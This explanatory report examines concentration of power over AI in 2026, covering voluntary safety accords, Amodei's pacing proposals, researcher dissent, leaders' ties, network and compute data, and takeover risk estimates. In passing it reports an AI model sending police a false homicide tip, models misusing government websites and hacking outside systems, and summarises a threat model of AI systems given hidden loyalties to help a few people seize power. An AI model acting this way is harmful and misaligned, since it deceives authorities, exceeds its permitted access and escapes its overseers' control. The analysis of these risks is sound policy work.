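The companies also had influence over the government. Brockman and his wife had given $25 million in 2025 to a political committee aligned with Trump. Nobody has shown that this money shaped the accord, but the terms suited the industry. Basu (2026) reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Amodei called the accord only "a start", while Sacks praised the companies for "accepting responsibility". Sacks evidently objected less to safety promises that the government did not enforce.

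Karpf's objection to self-regulation fully applies here. An auditor who depends on a company for work has a reason to be lenient. Companies choose their financial auditors too, but since the accounting scandals of the early 2000s a US oversight board has inspected the firms that audit listed companies. AI auditors have no comparable supervisor. Defenders of voluntary audits can fairly reply that these could begin within months, whereas Congress had passed no law requiring audits.

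In October, Anthropic disclosed that one of its models had sent police in Philadelphia a false tip about a homicide and that models had interacted improperly with government websites. The White House then announced that companies must report security incidents and repair the damage, and that this was "not optional". VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *AI takes on great experiment in self-rule*, call this a striking assertion of federal authority so soon after Trump had endorsed a voluntary system. It is unclear which law would let the White House punish a company that refused.

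### Amodei's November proposals and the December deadlines

In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) called for legislation with five elements: mandatory risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and measures to pace the frontier as a whole. Under the proposal, the government could block risky training, and a lab would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before letting a much stronger model help build the next one. Amodei rejected a general pause as infeasible and undesirable.

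The effect of such a wait depends on how often labs produce much stronger models. If a lab produced one every 180 days and stopped all work on the next one during the wait, each cycle would take 240 to 270 days, and progress would run at 67 to 75 percent of its former speed. The real slowdown would probably be smaller, because researchers could keep working with the older model.

Sacks again called the plan regulatory capture, according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). The charge is stronger than it was in September, because Amodei was now suggesting the contents of a law that would govern his own company. But the law would also let officials stop Anthropic's training runs, which a company seeking only protection from competitors would be unlikely to want. Congress can take Amodei's advice on the risks and still write the definitions and penalties itself.

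By early December his original three steps had advanced unevenly.

| Step | What had happened |
|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Anthropic had given staff of the nonprofit METR employee-like access, and OpenAI had made agreements with four outside groups |
| Coordination among democracies | Six American companies had accepted controls and audits, but no limit on pace |
| Coordination with authoritarian governments | The United States and China had set up a hotline for reporting incidents |

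The first row comes from Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* and OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (both 2026). Neither company can veto its evaluators' reports, but both can redact some information, and OpenAI can ask for delays. Each company could make these real concessions without its competitors' consent.

At the start of October, Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety despite progress at his summit with Xi Jinping, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026). His decision largely ruled out the third step. A hotline can help the two governments respond to an accident, but it does not slow either country's labs.

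Deadlines were added to the accord on 3 December. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. The deadlines make it possible to check whether the companies have kept at least part of their promise, but they remain voluntary. They also do not limit the pace of AI development, and no lab is known to have delayed a model because of an agreement with a competitor.

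### The researchers' revolt

The leaders also had to persuade their own employees. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) described a small number of elite researchers who were openly challenging executives at OpenAI and other labs. These researchers have power because they are scarce. The most sought-after had received pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars, and a lab that loses such people to a competitor may fall behind. An OpenAI investor told Curi that chief executives had to prioritise safety and embrace regulation to keep these researchers.

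At OpenAI, Brockman abandoned plans to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had criticised. The company also moved from resisting state regulation to supporting some of it, backing a transparency bill in Illinois and, at the last moment, a bill on independent audits in California. Employees told Curi that they had helped bring about the change, but an OpenAI spokesperson attributed it to what the company was seeing in its own technology. Employees have a reason to exaggerate their influence and the company has a reason to play it down, so it is uncertain exactly how much they contributed.

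Researchers had also made it harder for Anthropic to reach a deal with the Pentagon. When Coxon resigned in September, several colleagues who stayed at the company publicly endorsed his concerns. Amodei published his essay three days later. He did not give the resignation as a reason, but he is very unlikely to have ignored it.

Executives still had considerable power. On 1 October OpenAI fired three employees for allegedly mishandling sensitive information, which Curi took as a sign that the company would tolerate only so much dissent. Most researchers also cannot see everything their employer is doing. According to a New York Times report that Basu cites, OpenAI's executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before its models began hacking outside systems.

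The researchers can probably obstruct a deal to speed up more easily than one to slow down, because more than a thousand of them had asked for the means to pace AI. Altman or Amodei could therefore expect support inside his company for a cautious agreement and resignations over a reckless one. This limits the leaders' freedom but does not spread power very widely, because the researchers with the most leverage are a small group, and many have worked for more than one of the same few labs.

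## How concentrated power over AI was by December 2026

The leaders jointly called for a slowdown in September 2026, but the call is not known to have delayed any model, so it is little evidence of how much power they hold. Counts of personal ties, maps of the companies and figures on computing power are better evidence, though they partly conflict.

### The ties among Semafor's five men

The five men Semafor named form ten pairs. Under the strict rule used so far, a pair has a personal tie only if they founded a company together, they are known to have worked together, or one has invested in the other's company.

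| Pair | Personal tie | Tie between their companies |
|---|---|---|
| Hassabis and Suleyman | Co-founded DeepMind | None known |
| Hassabis and Amodei | Hassabis reportedly invested in Anthropic | Google owns Anthropic shares and supplies its computers |
| Hassabis and Musk | Musk invested in DeepMind | Google rents computers from SpaceX |
| Hassabis and Altman | None known | OpenAI rents computers from Google |
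| Suleyman and Musk | Musk invested in DeepMind | Microsoft began offering xAI's Grok models on its cloud in 2025 |
| Suleyman and Amodei | None known | Microsoft owns Anthropic shares and supplies computers |
| Suleyman and Altman | None known | Microsoft owns part of OpenAI and supplies computers |
| Amodei and Altman | Amodei worked under Altman at OpenAI | None known |
| Amodei and Musk | None known | Anthropic rents computers from SpaceX |
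| Altman and Musk | Co-founded OpenAI | None known |

Six of the ten pairs have a personal tie. The weakest evidence is for Hassabis's investment in Anthropic, which the Financial Times attributed to unnamed people. Without that tie, the total is five. A looser rule would add Amodei and Musk, whose time at OpenAI overlapped, and bring the total to seven.

Few of these ties are friendly. Only Hassabis's relations with Suleyman and with Amodei are known to be warm.

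If company ties also count, all ten pairs are linked. Two of the less familiar links appear in work by the research organisation Epoch AI. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) lists Google among SpaceX's computing customers, and its *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) mentions OpenAI's contract with Google.

The three pairs without a known company tie are Hassabis and Suleyman, Amodei and Altman, and Altman and Musk. They are also the only pairs who founded a company or worked at one together. If old colleagues tended to do business with one another, the pattern would be the reverse. Ten pairs are too few to prove anything, and the pattern has a simple commercial explanation. Anthropic and OpenAI sell similar products, so they have little to buy from each other, while both need computers from Google, Microsoft and others.

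### How the choice of people affects the count

A share of 60 percent sounds high, but Semafor chose people whose connections made a story. Its item links Suleyman to Hassabis, Hassabis to Amodei, Amodei to OpenAI, which Altman runs, and Altman to Musk. These links form a single chain through all five men. A chain of *n* people always has *n* − 1 ties, and *n* people form *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so the share of pairs with a tie must be at least

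(*n* − 1) / [*n*(*n* − 1)/2] = 2/*n*.

For five people the minimum is 40 percent, so Semafor's choice of examples guaranteed four of the six ties. The other six pairs could have turned out either way, and two of them have a tie, both because of Musk's investment in DeepMind.

Semafor left out Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, and Liang Wenfeng of the Chinese lab DeepSeek. None of them has a known personal tie to any of the five or to one another. Zuckerberg tried to buy DeepMind, but his offer failed, so it doesn't count as an investment. Adding the three makes 28 pairs and lowers the share with a personal tie from 60 to 21 percent. The true figure could be higher, since journalists have studied the history of DeepMind and OpenAI much more closely than Liang's career.

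More pairs are linked through their companies. Nvidia sells chips to Meta and to the other five men's companies or those companies' suppliers, and Meta has a large cloud contract with Google. That makes at least 17 of the 28 pairs linked, or 61 percent. Liang is the outsider on both counts, unless one includes the Nvidia chips DeepSeek used to train its earlier models.

A different list could produce almost any answer. For example, all 21 pairs among Anthropic's seven co-founders have a personal tie. A fairer test would choose people by their importance before looking for ties. *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (2025), a study of how AI executives talk about society, comes close. It covers the chief executives and chief technology officers of the five companies with the largest shares of the generative AI model market, and the managing partners of large venture capital firms that had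 invested in OpenAI or Anthropic. But it also includes Zuckerberg and Musk, as exceptions, for their public profile and involvement in AI.

### Whether ties change what companies do

Most research on ties between companies concerns interlocking directorates, in which companies share a director. Sociologists have studied them for decades without settling how much they matter. An older review, *Interlocking Directorates*, called the findings on their causes and effects weak and inconsistent. Mizruchi (1996), in *What Do Interlocks Do?*, reexamined those causes and effects when the field was growing but also attracting more criticism. Critics asked why shared directors mattered if nobody could show that they changed how companies behaved.

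Some studies do find a difference, particularly in how practices spread. In 1991 the sociologist Gerald Davis found that large American companies were more likely to adopt a "poison pill", a defence against hostile takeovers, if they shared directors with companies that already had one. This can happen without a conspiracy, because a director who has seen a defence work on one board can recommend it to another.

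The literature has grown since then, and *“What do interlocks do” revisited* (Smith and Sarabi, 2020) examined 718 publications that cite Mizruchi's review. Researchers still disagree about the effects of shared directors. *Who Sits Where?* (2026), a study of Indian boards, cites recent research that associates them with better social performance and less misconduct, but also with lower spending on research and development.

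It is hard to separate cause and effect in such studies. Two companies may appoint the same director because they already do business together, and the director would then have little to do with their later cooperation. Any study of AI leaders would have the same problem, since people who share an interest in advanced AI tend both to invest in one another's companies and to hold similar views.

Dense connections are also common in business. *Who Sits Where?* shows that 58.6 percent of about 55,000 directors at 37,123 Indian companies held positions at more than one company. *Interlocking Directorates*, on the website Who Rules America?, shows that 13 people linked the US bank Citigroup to 25 other corporations in 2005. None of the 25 was a bank, because US law generally forbids competitors to share directors.

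The AI leaders' ties connect direct competitors, which makes them more worrying than Citigroup's. But they are also weaker, because none of Semafor's five is known to sit on the board of another's company. A shared director reads both companies' confidential papers and votes on their plans, which a former colleague or a small early investor normally doesn't do. If researchers still disagree about what effect shared directors have, there is little reason to assume that looser ties change how AI companies behave.

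### Maps of the AI industry

The most detailed map of the industry, *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026), covers organisations rather than people. The researchers started with 36 developers of large AI models and searched Google month by month, from November 2022, for news of their partnerships, investments and other dealings. They then used a language model to extract every relationship mentioned in more than 13,000 documents. After cleaning, the network contained 4,520 organisations and 37,472 links. The researchers checked 50 relationships by hand and confirmed 45 in full. Of the other five, four had sources that could no longer be checked and one had the wrong status.

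Google had the most links, with 1,345, followed by Nvidia (1,163), Microsoft (1,031), OpenAI (981) and Anthropic (771). Each of these companies except Nvidia employs one of the men Semafor named. Musk's xAI ranked fifteenth, with 206 links. Ranking companies by who supplies whom, instead of by number of links, put suppliers such as the chipmaker TSMC at the top.

Their ranking has a milder version of Semafor's problem. The 15 best-connected organisations all belong to companies whose names the researchers used as search terms. These companies are probably central, but a search for news about OpenAI will find more of OpenAI's dealings than anyone else's. The links are also based on reported relationships, so a small partnership announced in a press release can count as much as a contract worth billions.

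Cen and colleagues found that the best-connected 10 percent of companies accounted for 80 percent of the links between companies. The calculation covers 3,677 companies, so the top 10 percent are about 368 companies, too many to call a small elite.

A standard measure of concentration, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), gives more weight to the largest companies. It adds up the squares of all the shares:

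HHI = *s*<sub>1</sub><sup>2</sup> + *s*<sub>2</sub><sup>2</sup> + … + *s*<sub>*n*</sub><sup>2</sup>.

A monopoly has an HHI of 1, and *n* equal companies have an HHI of 1/*n*, so 1/HHI gives the number of equal companies that would produce the same HHI. This number is 51 for the whole network, about 28 for links that involve AI models and 18 for computing hardware, the most concentrated part.

Market shares show much more concentration. *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* cites 2025 shares of 39 percent for Microsoft, 19 for Amazon, 15 for Google, 9 for OpenAI and 4 for Anthropic. These five alone produce an HHI of 0.22, about the same as a market split evenly among four or five companies. The 2023 US merger guidelines treat any market above 0.18 as highly concentrated. Microsoft and Amazon owed much of their share to selling other developers' models, so the figures are a better measure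 of who sells AI than of who makes it. They are also out of date, since Anthropic's sales have grown enormously. Still, Cen and colleagues expect that weighting their network by revenue would show more concentration.

It is also uncertain whether the network became more concentrated over time. Cen and colleagues conclude that it did, because the share held by the top 10 percent and the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality, both trended upward. But 1/HHI also rose, which means the links were spread across more companies. Both can happen when hundreds of small companies with one or two links enter a network, because their entry raises inequality even if the largest companies' shares shrink.

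The researchers also looked for clusters of organisations that deal mainly with one another. OpenAI was in a cluster with Microsoft, Anthropic with Amazon, and DeepSeek with other Chinese companies, while Google and Meta were in two separate clusters. This looks more like several competing blocs than a single group, although 55 percent of links connected different clusters.

*LLM Latent Edge Measurement* (2026) used companies' own disclosures instead of news. It found links between 149 pairs of companies, or 17.3 percent of all possible pairs, which implies that it covered 42 companies. They ranged from biotechnology to retail, and the largest connected group formed around Nvidia and the big cloud companies. Meta's link to Nvidia was among the strongest. Neither study can test Semafor's claim about personal ties, because *LLM Latent Edge Measurement* covers only companies and Cen and colleagues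 removed individuals from their analysis.

### Who owns and uses the computers

Ownership of AI chips is very concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Google alone owned about a quarter. The data covers chips made by Nvidia, Google, AMD, Amazon and China's Huawei, but not every AI chip.

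None of Semafor's five men runs any of these companies, and Musk is the only one of them who controls a large stock of AI chips of his own.

The labs' use of computing power is more evenly spread. Epoch AI measures it in H100 equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would provide the same computing power. The ranges below are wide because most labs do not publish their capacity.

| Lab | Estimated use, December 2025 | 90 percent range | Main owners of the computers |
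|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000 to 2,185,000 | Cloud companies |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000 to 2,549,000 | Google |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000 to 1,717,000 | Cloud companies |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000 to 1,638,000 | Meta |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000 to 700,000 | SpaceX |

The five estimates add up to the equivalent of about 6.1 million H100s. Chip makers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million by then, but new chips take time to install. If installation takes three months, about 16 million were running and the five labs used 38 percent of them. If it takes six months, about 12 million were running and the labs used roughly half. Epoch AI judged in May that the five probably used less than half. Much of the rest runs other software, such as the systems that choose advertisements and posts on social media.

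OpenAI and Anthropic may soon take a much larger share. Suppose that together they start with 20 percent of the world's computing power and quadruple it every year, while the world total only triples. After *t* years their share would be

20% × (4/3)<sup>*t*</sup>,

which comes to about 41 percent after two and a half years and 84 percent after five. Epoch AI offers this as an illustration, not a forecast. Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, adds some support for it. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in the whole of 2023, and OpenAI's spending was tripling each year.

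The labs can keep outgrowing the industry only until they use most of the world's AI chips. After that, they can grow only as fast as factories and data centres do. Epoch AI calculates that quadrupling every year would then require the industry, which already invests close to $1 trillion a year, to more than double its investment annually.

### How far ahead the leading labs are

Owning the most computers has not guaranteed the best models. In July 2026 the research firm SemiAnalysis described the market as a duopoly of OpenAI and Anthropic and ranked Google only fifth, according to 台灣產經新聞網's *OpenAI與Anthropic形成雙強格局 Google算力策略失誤跌落第五* (2026). SemiAnalysis blamed Google's decision to lease Anthropic up to a million of its AI chips without keeping the right to take them back. It also thought Meta might overtake Google within six months. Yet by November Google had largely closed its gap in coding.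 Since a third company could threaten the two leaders within four months, power was much less concentrated than the word "duopoly" suggests.

None of the leading AI companies has a large lead over the others. In June, Cotra (2026) wrote in *Could a company overpower nations?* that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had all been within a few months of each other and that customers could fairly easily switch between ChatGPT and Claude. This limits each company's power over its customers, who can leave if it raises prices or restricts what they may do.

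Open-weight models weaken the leaders' hold further. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) estimated that the best of them were four months behind the best closed models, slightly more than in October 2025. Wheatley (2026) writes in *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered* that Chinese companies have matched Anthropic's and OpenAI's best models at a much lower price. Epoch AI's estimate is more reliable because it comes from systematic measurement, and a model can match the best models on some tasks while trailing on others.

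How widely people use Chinese open-weight models is hard to measure. A company that runs one on its own machines does not have to tell the developer, so sales figures miss much of the use. Epoch AI says only that demand for such models may be surging. Their effect on power depends only partly on market share, however. A customer who could switch to a free model can negotiate from a stronger position even without switching, and a developer cannot take back a model once it is public.

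This check is limited because someone has to pay to train the next open-weight model, and running a large one takes many chips, most of which belong to the same few companies. Ownership of computers was thus the most concentrated form of power over AI, and access to good models was the least concentrated. Most of the people with the most control over the computers were not among those whose personal connections Semafor described.

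### How AI could give a few people lasting control

Measures of today's industry may miss the largest risk. According to figures in *Extreme power concentration*, published by the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, no company now earns as much as 1 percent of the world's income and no country earns more than a quarter. Some researchers think advanced AI could end this spread of power, because rulers and chief executives would no longer need the cooperation of many other people.

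Soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, and officials can leak an illegal order. AI researchers won concessions from their employers in 2026 because they were hard to replace. If AI systems could do all this work, a leader who controlled them would need far fewer people to cooperate. Strikes and resignations would lose their force, as would a boardroom revolt that depended on staff threatening to leave.

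*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes three ways AI might help a small group seize a state. The head of a government or company could replace staff with AI systems loyal only to that person. Someone who helps build the systems could give them a secret loyalty that is hard to detect, so they appear to serve an army or a ministry but really serve someone else. A few people could also keep the most powerful systems to themselves. The proposed safeguards include rules on legitimate use, technical measures to enforce them, and giving several independent groups the means to prevent a coup.

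The narrow gaps between labs might offer less protection than they seem to. Cotra argues that the situation would become extremely precarious if AI began to improve itself very quickly, even if the systems obeyed their owners. Suppose one lab leads by three months and its AI then makes research ten times faster. The lab could make 30 months of progress at the old pace before its rivals reach the same point. A three-month lead, which means little to customers today, could then become militarily important.

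One lab might not pull so far ahead. Even if it came up with research ideas faster, it would still need chips to test them, and at the end of 2025 even OpenAI used only about a tenth of the world's AI computing power. Rivals could also hire away its staff, as they often have, or steal its results. The danger would grow if the leading labs came to use most of the world's chips, as in Epoch AI's illustration.

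### An estimate of the risk

nonplus (2026), in *Paths to extreme power concentration*, put a number on the danger in November. The essay, which also appeared in the newsletter of the research group Forethought, gives a chance of about 23 percent that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future. Routes that involve only the leader of an AI company account for about 8 percentage points, or roughly a third of the total.

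These figures assume that superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, arrives this century and that researchers solve the alignment problem of making AI reliably do what the people in control intend. Someone who doubts either should give a lower figure for this kind of takeover. With an even chance that both hold, for example, the 23 percent would become 11.5 percent and the 8 percent would become 4 percent. These lower figures would not mean that the future is safer overall, since one way for the assumptions to fail is that nobody controls the AI.

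The numbers are the judgement of one author, nonplus, who combined gut estimates with a simple model whose inputs were also gut estimates. The ranges are wide, and there are no similar past cases to check the forecast against. The difference between 23 percent and, say, 15 or 35 therefore means little.

nonplus ranks company leaders as less dangerous than heads of government because their own governments can notice when a company is growing too strong and block it. The two largest risks it identifies are that an autocracy overtakes the democracies in AI and that the elected head of a democracy teams up with a leading AI company. Friendship between the heads of rival labs is not central to either. If nonplus is right, ties between a lab and a president or prime minister deserve more attention than one scientist's old investment in another's company.

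### Altman's warning

In an August 2026 interview with the podcaster David Senra, Altman said he worried that a handful of companies or people might end up controlling AI and leave everyone else without a say. Wheatley reports that he thought fear of AI might bring this about, because frightened people could decide that "we should trade off a lot of liberty for safety".

Wheatley took this as a barely disguised attack on Amodei, who had called in June for governments to have the power to block dangerous AI systems. Altman did not name Amodei in the remarks Wheatley quotes. Amodei is not known to have answered directly, but he had already expressed much the same worry. Fortune (2026) reported that in February he told the Indian investor Nikhil Kamath he was deeply uneasy that power in AI had concentrated so quickly and so much by accident. He spoke of "a certain randomness" in how a few people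 came to lead the industry.

One objection to Altman's position is that he runs one of the few companies he was warning about. OpenAI released two open-weight models in 2025 but keeps its most powerful models closed. Anthropic has released no open-weight models, and in July it declined to endorse them. Altman and Amodei can both sincerely dislike the concentration of power while their companies add to it. Less than three weeks after his interview was published, Altman supported Amodei's call to slow down.

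They differ mainly over the remedy, and nonplus's estimate partly supports each of them. The risk from company leaders looks fairly small mainly because a government can halt a lab's work, which supports Amodei's position. But most of the estimated risk involves a head of government, and a law that lets officials block some labs could also let them favour a friendly one. Who holds the power to block labs, and whether courts and legislatures can overrule them, would matter more than whether the labs' leaders like one another.
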